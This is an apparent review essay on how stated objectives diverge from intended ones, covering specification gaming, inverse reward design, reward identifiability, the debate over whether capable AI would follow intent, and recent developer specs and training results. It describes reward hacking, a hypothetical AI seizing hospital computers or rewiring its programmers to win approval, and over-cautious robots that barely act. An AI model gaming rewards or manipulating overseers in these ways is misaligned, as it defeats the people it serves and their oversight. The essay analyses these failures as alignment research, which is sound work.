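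Wishes seem safer than they are because people don't consider plans that would appal them. Yudkowsky gives the real example of some early biologists who thought that if evolution favoured groups with small populations, individual animals would restrain their breeding. The biologists had considered only the solution they would have chosen themselves. When researchers imposed that kind of selection in the laboratory, the animals turned to cannibalism, especially of immature females.

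How far a wish goes wrong depends on how powerful the thing granting it is. The Outcome Pump only changes the odds. If it resets time after 99% of heads and 1% of tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads. Suppose that without the pump, an ordinary rescue that leaves the mother 30 metres away has a 10% chance of happening, and an explosion that throws her 100 metres has a 0.01% chance. The explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only if the pump accepts outcomes at 100 metres more than 1,000 times as often as outcomes at 30 metres. If the pump favours distance less strongly than that, the crude wish would probably get her rescued. Yudkowsky allows for this by exempting genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent.

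A single rescue probably doesn't require "an entire human morality." Choosing an acceptable outcome can take far less information than describing everything a person values, as the discussion of Marklund and colleagues' bound showed. The argument is more convincing for long-term or wide-ranging wishes, where it is hard to predict which values will matter.

In a 2024 note, Yudkowsky stresses that the argument concerns what a powerful AI would have to value, not what it could understand. A machine might know that the wisher wants the mother alive and still maximise her distance from the building. How literally current AI systems take their instructions is a separate dispute.

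### Broad and narrow utility functions

Yudkowsky's wisher faces the dilemma that Neth raises for decision theory. A *broad* utility function depends on many features of the world and is too complicated to write down, but a *narrow* one, which depends on only a few features, such as money, fails under optimisation pressure.

Neth compares this to a debate about induction in the 1940s. Rudolf Carnap had developed a formal logic for reasoning from evidence, and Nelson Goodman objected that its results depended on which predicates one chose as basic. Carnap agreed that a further theory would have to settle that choice. Decision theory is likewise a method for maximising a utility function that has to come from outside the theory.

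The contract for peas partly escapes the dilemma. Its text is narrow, but nobody expects the farmer to maximise what it specifies regardless of the consequences, and courts and custom can fill in what it omits if there is a dispute. This depends on people being able to correct a mistake afterwards, as when a court orders a refund for rotten peas. A later ruling would not help the mother in the burning building.

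### What the author intended and what the agent pursues

All these arguments give reasons to think that the author of an objective wanted something wider than the text, but they don't show that the agent pursues it. The designers of the racing boat wanted it to finish the course, but it went round in circles. Even when the agent does act as the author wants, as with the worker who walks around the vase, the employer's wish to keep the vase intact doesn't guarantee that the worker will.

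An agent may also pursue a wider objective that isn't the author's. Kerr compares American soldiers in the Second World War and in Vietnam, where the army wanted to win and most soldiers at the front wanted to get home alive. In the Second World War they went home when the war was won, so taking a hill served both purposes. In Vietnam they went home when their tour of duty ended, whether or not the war was won, and disobedience was reportedly much more common. Kerr admits that this is an oversimplification, and some soldiers in both wars fought out of patriotism. But if the account is roughly right, a general in 1944 could not have told from the soldiers' obedience whether they shared the army's objective, and the difference became visible only in Vietnam, where soldiers could go home without winning.

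The two claims therefore need different evidence. Kerr reports that in Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists examined elderly and disabled people whose competence was in question, and earned $325 for finding a person incapacitated but only $125 otherwise. Of 598 cases that began and ended in 1993, 570 ended with a finding of incapacity. The county presumably intended to protect people who couldn't look after themselves and to leave everyone else alone. Records of how it set up the hearings might confirm that, but they couldn't show what the psychiatrists were pursuing. The 95% rate can't show that either, because only clear cases may have reached a hearing. A comparison with similar cases under a flat fee would be much better evidence.

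### Objectives that are complete as stated

Some objectives are complete, and an agent who reads more into them makes a mistake. The rules of chess define checkmate, so a program that wins in sixty dull moves has done what its programmers asked. A player who throws away a winning position because spectators would enjoy a closer game has misunderstood the task. Neth says that narrow utility functions are implausible "at least for most of us", which allows that some people may care only about money. An adviser who steered such a person's savings towards good causes would be serving the adviser's own values.

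Kerr's more cynical version is that some reward systems look foolish only because observers believe what the people in charge say they want. Judges in many parts of the United States campaigned on being tough on crime, while defence lawyers supplied most of their campaign money and the law barred prosecutors from contributing. Kerr suggests that in cases like this, the people who give the rewards may already be getting the behaviour they want. An observer who interprets the rewards as a clumsy attempt at some nobler aim would then be wrong about what those people want.

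I think the chess example is right about what counts as winning, but it doesn't cover everything a player might do to win. A program that took over a hospital's computers to search more moves might still deliver a legal checkmate. "Win the game" is a complete instruction for a program that can only move pieces, but it leaves out nearly everything the programmers care about when the program can act in the wider world.

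One way to find out whether an objective is complete is to describe an unwelcome way of meeting it and ask the person who set it whether that would count. A chess programmer will accept a win that takes sixty dull moves, but a buyer who ordered peas will reject rotten ones. The answer is most useful before anyone has something to gain from it. A buyer who has since found cheaper peas elsewhere has a reason to claim that the order included an unstated condition, even if it didn't.

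## How can a wider objective be inferred from a narrow one?

An agent can't always ask its designer what an objective leaves out, but it can reason about how the designer chose that objective. Designers often choose a reward function by trial and error. They try one in the situations they have in mind, watch what the robot does, and adjust the reward until the robot behaves well. The final reward is therefore good evidence of what they want in those situations but poor evidence of what they want elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turns this idea into a mathematical method.

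### From the stated reward to the true one

In ordinary reward design, a designer knows what they want and looks for a reward function that will produce it. In *inverse reward design*, the robot starts from the reward function and infers what the designer probably wanted. To do this, it needs to know which training environment the designer had in mind, so that it can infer which true rewards would have made that reward function a sensible choice there.

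Each reward in the model is a weighted sum. A path through the environment has features, such as the number of steps on grass, and the reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Let w* stand for the true weights, w̃ for the weights the designer wrote down, and M̃ for the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w* · φ(ξ)])

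The left side is the probability that a designer who truly wants w* writes down w̃. On the right, ξ is the path the robot takes through M̃ when it optimises w̃, and φ(ξ) lists that path's features, so w* · φ(ξ) is the path's true value to the designer. E takes the average, because the robot may not always follow the same path. β measures the designer's skill. A designer with a β of zero picks rewards at random, and one with a very large β nearly always picks the best one available. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing the right side by its total over all the rewards the designer could have written gives the probabilities.

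Bayes' rule then turns the formula around:

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) × P(w*)

Here P(w*) is the *prior*, the robot's belief about the true weights before it sees the stated reward. The result is the *posterior*, its belief afterwards.

Suppose a designer, Alice, can choose between two rewards. One sends the robot along a dirt path and the other sends it across the grass. If she dislikes grass, the dirt path is worth 5 to her and the grass route 3. If she likes grass, the values are reversed. With β = 1, an Alice who dislikes grass chooses the dirt-path reward with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e³), or about 88%, while an Alice who likes grass chooses it with probability about 12%. A robot that initially considers both preferences equally likely and receives the dirt-path reward should therefore assign a probability of about 88% to her disliking grass. With β = 2, that probability rises to about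 98%.

If the training environment contained no lava, however, the stated reward doesn't change the robot's belief about whether Alice minds it. She would value both routes the same either way, so her attitude to lava doesn't affect which reward she is likely to write. This is true even if the stated reward includes a weight for lava, because any other weight would have produced the same behaviour in training.

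### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland, where Alice's robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, which Alice never thought about but wants the robot to avoid.

A robot that is unsure how lava affects the reward can still drive into it. Suppose a shortcut crosses one square of lava and scores 9 before counting the lava, while a detour scores 7. The robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. On average the shortcut is worth 9, so a robot that maximises its expected reward takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used a cautious planner, which draws a sample of possible true rewards and scores each path by its lowest reward in that sample. In the worst case the shortcut is worth −1 and the detour 7, so the robot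 takes the detour.

Worst-case planning needs a common reference point for comparing candidate rewards, because adding 100 to the value of every path under one candidate doesn't change which paths that candidate favours but may stop it from ever being the worst case. The researchers tried several reference points, and the best was the average features of the paths that the stated reward produced in training. With this reference point, an uncertain robot tends to fall back on what it did in training.

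They set up four versions of the problem:

| Version | How the robot perceives lava | What a robot that takes its reward literally may do |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Lava has its own indicator, with a weight that Alice never tested | Drive straight through |
| Reward hacking | One sensor reads lava as grass and another reads it as the target | Head for the lava as if it were the target |
| Raw observations | Each square gives 50 measurements, and the reward is a formula fitted to samples of dirt, grass and target | Follow an arbitrary score |
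| Classifier | Software labels every square as dirt, grass or target | Head for lava that the software has labelled as the target |

The reward-hacking version is modeled on the boat race, with the two sensors in place of points and winning. The sensors agreed throughout training but disagreed afterwards. A robot that uses inverse reward design can tell that Alice might have meant either sensor, so it goes to a target where both agree.

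The researchers counted how often the robot touched lava. The cautious robot avoided it reliably in the first two versions, and the results with raw observations were similar. The classifier version was much harder for all the methods, because the software has a fair chance of labeling at least one square of lava as the target.

Nobody outside the research team wrote a reward for these tests, and in the first two versions the researchers drew the stated reward at random. The results support the inference if the model of the designer is right, but they don't test whether real designers fit that model. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, the robot's caution would also make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. It might therefore do very little in a place full of unfamiliar things.

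### What a speaker could have said instead

People make similar inferences when they listen to each other. Someone who hears that "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that some are not, although the sentence would also be true if all of them were. The listener assumes that a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Linguists call this *pragmatic* interpretation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the designer to the speaker and the stated reward to the sentence.

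A machine can use the same reasoning to decide where to stop. In an example from *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (2017), a program follows directions through a simulated building. A program that interprets the directions literally accepts any route that fits the words, and it goes too far, stopping at a sofa. One that models the speaker stops earlier, because it infers that a person who wanted it to reach the sofa would have described the route differently.

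*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) shows that the two kinds of inference are equivalent if the listener knows the speaker's *horizon*, roughly how far into the future the speaker is thinking. A wrong guess about the horizon can make pragmatic listening worse than literal listening. Suppose a friend says "take the left path" because of a puddle that will be gone tomorrow. A listener who assumes the friend was thinking of the whole year will draw a false conclusion about the paths. The paper also tests a listener that starts undecided between six horizons. This listener draws weaker conclusions about what the speaker values but avoids this mistake.

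The benefit of pragmatic interpretation also depends on the kind of sentence. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), it raised the listener's reward by an average of 0.42 across 1,203 instructions but slightly lowered the reward across 1,569 descriptions. Taken literally, an instruction covers only the choice at hand, so the listener can gain much by working out the values behind it. A description already states some of those values, and a listener who looks for more may depart from its literal meaning.

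People reveal what they want through more than written rewards and spoken instructions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, cover many other behaviors in one framework, including demonstrating a task, comparing two results, pushing a robot away and switching it off. In each case the person picks one option from a set, often without meaning to communicate anything, and the robot infers what the person would have to want for that choice to make sense.

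### Choosing what to ask

Sometimes the designer is available for questions but doesn't know what they forgot. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an assistant that buys flights. Alice rewards it for low prices, and it picks a $6 flight with a stopover. She adds a penalty for stopovers, and it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted. She never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, and the assistant later buys one.

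Ordinary inverse reward design can't infer what she thinks of overnight flights, because her reward function is evidence only that the $7 flight was the best available. In Mindermann and colleagues' method, she chooses between two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One would lead the agent to buy the $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wouldn't have picked either flight, but her choice of the second function shows that she would pay more to avoid flying at night.

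The assistant looks for the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | true reward)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the assistant's uncertainty about Alice's answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew her true reward. When the assistant can't predict her answer because she is torn between the options, both terms are 1 bit and it gains no information by asking. It gains 1 bit if she would answer without hesitation but it can't predict which option she would choose.

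Repeated small questions can reveal much more than one large choice. A designer who picks the best of five reward functions gives one of five possible answers, but comparing them in pairs can reveal which of 120 possible rankings the designer holds. In simulations, as few as five small questions, even randomly chosen ones, produced better results in new environments than the original method. Carefully chosen questions did better still. The assistant can also ask the designer to adjust the weight of a single feature, for instance with a slider, while the others stay fixed.

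The designers in these simulations were programs whose mistakes followed the formula for β, with exactly the value the assistant assumed, so real people's answers would probably be less useful. This kind of question also would not have saved the robot in Lavaland. If the training environment has no lava, Alice cannot compare how different reward functions make the robot treat it. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing new training environments to expose such gaps.

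### Several stated rewards for one true reward

A designer may find it easier to write several narrow objectives than one wide one. Imagine a robot arm that has to move around a home without coming too close to people's heads or to a fragile vase. Changing the weights to fix its behaviour in one room often spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each room and treat every one as an observation of the same true reward:

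P(θ | θ̃₁, …, θ̃ₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(θ̃₁ | θ, M̃₁) × … × P(θ̃ₙ | θ, M̃ₙ)

Here θ is a candidate for the true reward, and θ̃₁ is the reward the designer wrote for the first environment, M̃₁. Each factor comes from the inverse reward design formula.

The factors can be multiplied only if the stated rewards are *conditionally independent* given the true reward. That is, once we know the true reward and the environments, seeing one stated reward doesn't help us predict another. Suppose the first room's reward favours "the designer cares about the vase" by four to one and the second room's favours it by three to one. Multiplied together, they favour it by twelve to one. But if the designer simply copied the weight for the vase from the first room to the second, the second reward adds no evidence and the odds should still be four to one. The same problem arises if the designer carries one misconception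 from room to room. In both cases, multiplying the factors makes the robot far too confident.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 on a simulated robot arm. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51% less time on average than writing one reward for all of them, and led to 70% less *regret* in new environments, where regret is how far the robot falls short of the best possible result. In a wider set of experiments the reductions were smaller, at 26% for time and 44% for regret. The method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When environments contained only two, or all five, it did about as well as writing a single reward.

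Part of the benefit came from dividing up the work. When the researchers treated the single reward as evidence too, its results improved, but separate rewards still did better. The researchers also gave participants an unusual advantage by showing them the path the robot should take. Someone designing a reward for their own home would first have to decide what they wanted.

### Candidates and errors

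None of these methods can find a true objective that isn't among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what Alice wants, and the robot might not notice. In one of Mindermann and colleagues' experiments, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but the agent considered only simple weighted sums. It became nearly certain of its answer and then did badly in new environments. This is a small, measured example of the danger described in *Goodhart's Curse*, where an agent grows confident about a target its designers defined wrongly. When the candidates included combinations of features, the agent could learn about them even from questions about simple sums.

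The model of the designer's mistakes can also be wrong. A single β describes someone who makes random errors, and fewer of them when more is at stake, but not someone with a consistent blind spot. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) ask what a robot should do when two pieces of evidence conflict because at least one error model is wrong. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may say it to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation.

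Suppose Alice's words imply she likes toast better by 10 points, and her habits imply she likes cake better by 10. The robot assumes each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. If it treats the two as independent evidence and multiplies their likelihoods, it infers a preference of zero with a standard deviation of 0.7. The robot is then almost certain that Alice is indifferent, which neither source suggested. A sensible robot would become less certain when its sources disagree this badly.

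Krasheninnikov and colleagues simulate a robot that divides its time between following two rewards, in many different proportions. For each proportion, they find a single reward that would produce the same behaviour, and they keep all of these as candidates. They prove that optimising any candidate is at least as good, by the true reward, as optimising the worse of the two original rewards.

The method still relies on an assumption about the kind of mistakes people make in specifying rewards. Suppose one reward gives 3 points for cake and the other gives 3 for toast, while both give 1 for pasta. Cake and toast both start with dough, and pasta uses the flour directly. If one of the two rewards is entirely correct, the robot should make dough now and ask later. If any individual number could be wrong, then cake and toast might both be worthless, and the robot should leave the flour alone. Krasheninnikov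 and colleagues have a version of the method for each assumption.

### Different rewards, the same behaviour

Even if the agent has the right candidates and the right error model, many rewards may fit the evidence equally well. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described this problem, which they called degeneracy, for robots that infer a reward by watching an expert. The simplest case is a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviour optimal, including the expert's. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible, but this is only a rule of thumb. Inverse reward design has the same problem because it uses the stated reward only as evidence of what behaviour is good in training. One of its approximations treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it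 β times.

The ambiguity is often harmless. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable under various kinds of evidence, even with unlimited data. If the robot will act in the environment it learned from, most kinds of evidence are enough to find the best policy, because that policy is best under all the remaining candidate rewards.

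Two candidate rewards that fit behavior equally well in one environment can disagree when the environment changes. Suppose that opening a door leads to room A half the time and room B the other half. One candidate gives 10 points for A and none for B, and the other does the reverse. Both make the door worth 5 points on average, so nobody can tell which is right by watching how people use the door. In a new building where the door leads to A 90% of the time, it is worth 9 under the first candidate and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if enough of the environment changes like this, the learned reward can be almost anything in the places that changed. Their result requires rewards that depend on where an action leads.

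Evidence from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that in one standard model, a person's actions in two sufficiently different environments help to identify the reward, as do actions in a single environment under two different rates of discounting the future. In inverse reward design, the robot instead keeps every candidate reward that fits and plans cautiously. This makes ambiguity less dangerous, but a robot with too many candidates may be too cautious to be useful.

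### Telling a mistake from a preference

Observing a person in more environments leaves a deeper ambiguity unresolved. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The observer wants to split this behaviour into a reward (what the person wants) and a *planner* (how the person turns wants into actions, biases included). Any reward fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. If Alice eats cake, she could be a rational person who loves cake, a weak-willed person who would rather be healthy, or a perverse person who hates cake and always does the opposite of what she wants.

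Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. One very simple explanation is that Alice values doing exactly what she does, which takes little more to describe than the behaviour itself. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives another explanation about as simple as the original. A realistic account also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For example, an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the simple explanations exist, at least in any reasonable programming language, but they argue only informally that a realistic account must be more complex.

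The formula for inverse reward design has the same symmetry. Reversing the signs of β and every true weight leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A competent designer who dislikes grass and a perverse one who loves grass but reliably writes the worst possible reward would therefore produce identical evidence. The method rules out the second designer only because it assumes β is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because observation alone can't supply them. They point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions.

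I think the assumption is safer for a written reward than for behaviour in general. Someone who writes a reward, watches the robot and adjusts the numbers is at least trying to get what they want, which isn't always true of someone eating cake. But a positive β doesn't deal with blind spots, which are the main reason to look beyond the stated reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies both ambiguity and wrong models of behaviour. It gives exact conditions for how wrong some common models can be before the inference fails, and concludes that neither problem will ever fully disappear outside very narrow domains.

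### Language models as designers and as subjects

Much of the recent work involves language models, which can now write reward functions. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes systems in which a model turns a task description into reward code, trains an agent on it, and revises the code based on the results. *RDA* (2026) restates the reward design problem for this setting. The designer gives an instruction, such as a text or a video, and the aim is to find the reward function that trains the policy whose behaviour best matches the instruction, as scored by a separate function. The instruction replaces the true reward, so anything it leaves out will be missing from the result unless the scoring function supplies it. A robot using inverse reward design to interpret such a reward would also need a model of the language model's mistakes, which may not resemble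 a person's.

Other researchers apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models themselves, to look for the objective a model actually pursues. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) proposes a Bayesian framework for checking and refining a model's objectives, and *IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to detect and reduce reward hacking. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies to this work too, because the same outputs could come from a model that pursues a bad objective well or a good one badly.

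Inference can't add information the designer never supplied. In Marklund and colleagues' model of catastrophe, a reward an agent infers from people's choices is still a proxy, so their bound applies to an agent that simply maximises it. Inverse reward design can do better in Lavaland only because the robot doesn't commit to one inferred reward. It stays unsure about the lava and takes the longer route.

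## Do AI systems follow an objective as written or as meant?

A robot that uses inverse reward design treats its reward as evidence of what its designers want because they programmed it to. Most AI systems are not programmed this way. Long before anyone could test it, people argued about whether a sufficiently intelligent machine would treat its instructions as evidence anyway, just because it could see that they were not producing what its designers intended.

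### The incoherence argument

In a well-known scenario, somebody programs a superintelligent machine to maximise human happiness, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore (2014) argues in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that no such machine could exist. We would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed the drip as the route to universal happiness, so it is odd to call a machine superintelligent if it proposes the same thing.

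Loosemore argues that any machine that reasons about the real world must know that its reasoning can fail, because its abstract concepts fit the world loosely, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short. In the scenario, its programmers tell it that the drip plan comes from this kind of fault, but it carries on regardless. Loosemore thinks it could do so only under a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", which stops it from ever doubting its conclusions. But a machine can't coherently hold that doctrine and also know that it is fallible. Loosemore expects it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more account of context, so that even the worst-designed machine would make itself safe.

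Loosemore associates the doctrine with one type of design, in which a machine stores its goals as explicit statements and calculates which action satisfies them best. Nobody had built a general intelligence that way at the time. In the alternative design, many weak constraints act on one another at once, so no single badly worded goal can control the system's behavior. Loosemore counts human beings, who then numbered about seven billion, as working examples of this second type.

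Programmers might also add code that checks a plan against what they meant. Yudkowsky had already warned that a machine might rewire the programmers' brains to make them approve. Loosemore asks why a machine that must check before it acts would rewire anyone before checking. They seem to have had different rules in mind. The rule "Do nothing until the programmers approve it" forbids unapproved rewiring. But if the rule is "Maximise the programmers' satisfaction with the code", which is close to Yudkowsky's example, rewiring is allowed and may be the most effective way to comply. The check is therefore another written objective, and its wording matters as much as the wording of the first.

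### Knowing what someone meant and caring about it

Rob Bensinger of MIRI had already answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument with the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". On this view, a superintelligent machine would understand its makers' intentions, perhaps better than they do, and would know that they would hate the drip. But that knowledge changes what the machine does only if its goal depends on what they meant. If they mistakenly wrote a goal that rewards dopamine, the machine makes no error by pursuing it.

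MIRI's 2017 technical agenda makes a comparison with humans. Natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but people who learn this don't decide that contraceptives are abhorrent. They understand the process that made them but don't want to serve it. The comparison also bears on another of Loosemore's claims, that a machine capable of such a blunder about happiness would blunder everywhere else and so be easy to stop. People who use contraceptives are not confused about biology or prone to blunders in general.

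Loosemore's argument assumes that the machine treats its written goal as a conclusion that could be wrong, such as one about what its programmers want. Their protest is then evidence against the goal. A machine that takes the definitional reading would learn from the same protest only that its programmers are unhappy. It might repeatedly check whether the drip produces the most dopamine without ever doubting that dopamine is the aim.

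Bensinger's reply assumes that the machine's goal is separate from its knowledge and does not refer to its makers' intentions. Programmers could try to write a goal that does refer to those intentions, but Bensinger objects that they would have to get it right at the start, while they still understand their own values poorly and the machine is not yet intelligent enough to help. Even if the goal were "When you are wise enough, adopt the values we should have given you", somebody would have to turn that sentence into code and define its terms. The mature machine may recognize exactly what is wrong with the definition and still follow it.

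The slogan overstates what this argument supports. The argument shows that a machine could know what people meant and not care, but not how likely this is. But Loosemore claimed that such a machine is incoherent, not just unlikely, and people's attitude to natural selection is a good reason to reject that claim.

### Language models and the value misspecification argument

Both sides imagined that programmers would write a goal and a machine would optimise it, but developers make language models differently. They first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, which teaches it a lot about what people want. They then train it on scores that people or automated graders give to its answers. After that, users set it tasks in ordinary words.

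The user's instruction and the training reward are both declared objectives. The model reads the instruction and can interpret it literally or generously. It doesn't normally read the reward, but the reward shapes how it interprets everything else. A model could therefore be very good at working out what its users mean and still have learned, from its reward, to aim at something else.

Machine learning avoids part of the difficulty that Yudkowsky's wishes illustrate. In an interview summarised in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel points out that nobody can specify precisely how to recognise a face or fly a helicopter, yet machine learning systems do both. Such systems might learn human preferences in the same way.

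Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, considers the question using GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models. Barnett accepts that MIRI's researchers never expected advanced AI to misunderstand people, but argues that there is an intermediate step between an AI that understands human values and one that cares about them. That step is a function that developers could consult and that rates any outcome about as well as an ordinary person would. Developers would be better off with this function than with an AI that merely understands human values, because such an AI might lie about what it knows or stay silent. MIRI called the task of producing the function "value identification", and Barnett collects passages in which its researchers treat it as hard.

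In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares discussed the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and the first difficulty he raised was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. GPT-4 can explain what is wrong with a flooded room, and it generally does what its user intended. Barnett concludes that value identification is easier than MIRI had suggested, even if making an AI care about those values remains as hard as ever.

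Soares instead recalls that people had always expected an AI to be able to read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what they value, and that the hard part was making it care. Bensinger, speaking for Yudkowsky too, conceded that such good language ability had arrived earlier than they predicted. In 2010 Yudkowsky had approved of a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English."

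Language models come to understand language while they are still weak enough to correct, and this timing weakens Bensinger's argument about getting the goal right at the start. If machines understood language only once they were powerful, their understanding would come too late to help anyone write their goals. Because it comes earlier, developers can use it to shape the model's behaviour, for example by having a model judge answers against written principles.

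Barnett is less convincing on what such a function could be used for. A function that answers questions sensibly isn't necessarily safe to maximise. GPT-4's rating of an outcome is only a proxy, and a powerful search could exploit its mistakes, as happened when researchers overoptimised learned reward models. Barnett replies that Yudkowsky's essay on wishes requires only the judgements an ordinary person would make, so a higher standard is unreasonable. That may be a fair reading of the essay, but it doesn't help an engineer, because ordinary people's judgements also fail under enough optimisation pressure. The letters GPT-4 drafts are usually fine, perhaps partly because nobody is searching through billions of drafts for the one it rates highest.

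About a year later, Barnett restated the main point without relying on what MIRI had once believed. He argued that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended and rarely follow the literal words to an extreme. This claim is about what models do, so it can't be tested just by checking whether they know human values.

### What a model says about curing cancer

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it gives every living person tumours because that is the fastest way to test treatments. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asked GPT-4o, a model that is now old, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When Thorstad asked whether it would consider infecting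 all living humans with tumours to speed up the research, it refused, saying that the purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering.

Thorstad had called the cure the "sole aim", but GPT-4o still treated it as part of a wider aim. It responded similarly to an example from an earlier experiment, in which a simple system trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. When asked about hoarding keys, GPT-4o replied that this would be a poor strategy because the game gave points for opened chests.

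Thorstad's broader aim is to rebut the argument that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. One version of that argument relies on badly specified goals, and Thorstad replies that we can't just assume a superintelligent system would need to be given its goals as crude, hard-coded instructions. The conversation supports this reply, since even a mediocre model identified the flaw in Russell's plan.

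GPT-4o's answers are much weaker evidence about how a model would act. GPT-4o had no laboratory, no deadline and no score to improve, and Thorstad named the harm in the second question. A better test would let a model discover, deep into a long task, a harmful shortcut that would raise its score, when nobody had mentioned ethics. GPT-4o's first answer comes slightly closer because it left out the tumours before anyone brought them up, but a model can easily leave a plan off a list when it has no use for it.

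### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers now explicitly ask for the evidential reading. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand human intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A statement quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) calls faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach".

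In passages reproduced in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the Spec warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in the cases its users didn't anticipate, where they most need its help. It also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. If a user asks for help sending an angry email they would probably regret, the model may mention the likely regret and help them think it over, but it shouldn't treat its forecast as a decision the user has already made.

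An instruction is evidence of what its author wants now, and perhaps of what the author would want after more thought, but these can differ. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model may act on a reasonable inference about what the user wants now, but should consult the user about what they would want after more thought. The same approach applies to instructions from developers and from OpenAI, including those in the Spec, so OpenAI wants its models to read even its own rules as evidence of what it means.

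Mowshowitz welcomes the discussion of letter and spirit but complains that many of the new examples are too easy. If every consideration in an example points to the same answer, a model can't learn from it which one should win when they conflict. This matters for objectives because a model that follows the wording and one that follows the intent will agree about most easy cases.

The Model Spec sets out an objective for the behaviour of OpenAI's models, which they may not meet. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes. The document is very good evidence of what OpenAI wants its models to do, but finding out what they have learned requires testing them.

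### Teaching a model the reasons

Training can move a model's behaviour towards what developers mean, at least in tests. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, a set of experiments on older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then tested how it behaved when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Its misbehaviour on that test fell to about zero, so something it learned from advising people on their choices carried over to its own.

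Training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. For comparison, the researchers trained directly on cases like those in the test, which raised test scores but didn't improve the results of separate audits.

When the training cases resembled the test, the test score became a target and no longer reliably showed how the model would behave elsewhere. The training on advice and reasons did not resemble the test, so a good result was less likely to come from learning the test itself. We would expect a good result if the model had learned something about the purpose behind its rules, though it could also have learned a broad habit of acting like a well-behaved character.

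These results count against a strong version of "knows but doesn't care", which holds that a model's behaviour would stay the same even if it better understood what its developers want. Training that explained what Anthropic wanted changed the model's behaviour. But the explanation worked by altering the model through training, and Bensinger never denied that developers could change a machine's goals this way. The results also come from fictional dilemmas, which put a model under less pressure than a long task with a score at the end.

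### Siding with the grader

Much of a current model's training is scored. When the task is to fix a program, for example, the user and the developer normally want it fixed and the grader rewards fixing it, so good work doesn't show which of the three the model has learned to serve. Similarly, Kerr's general couldn't tell from soldiers' obedience in 1944 why they obeyed.

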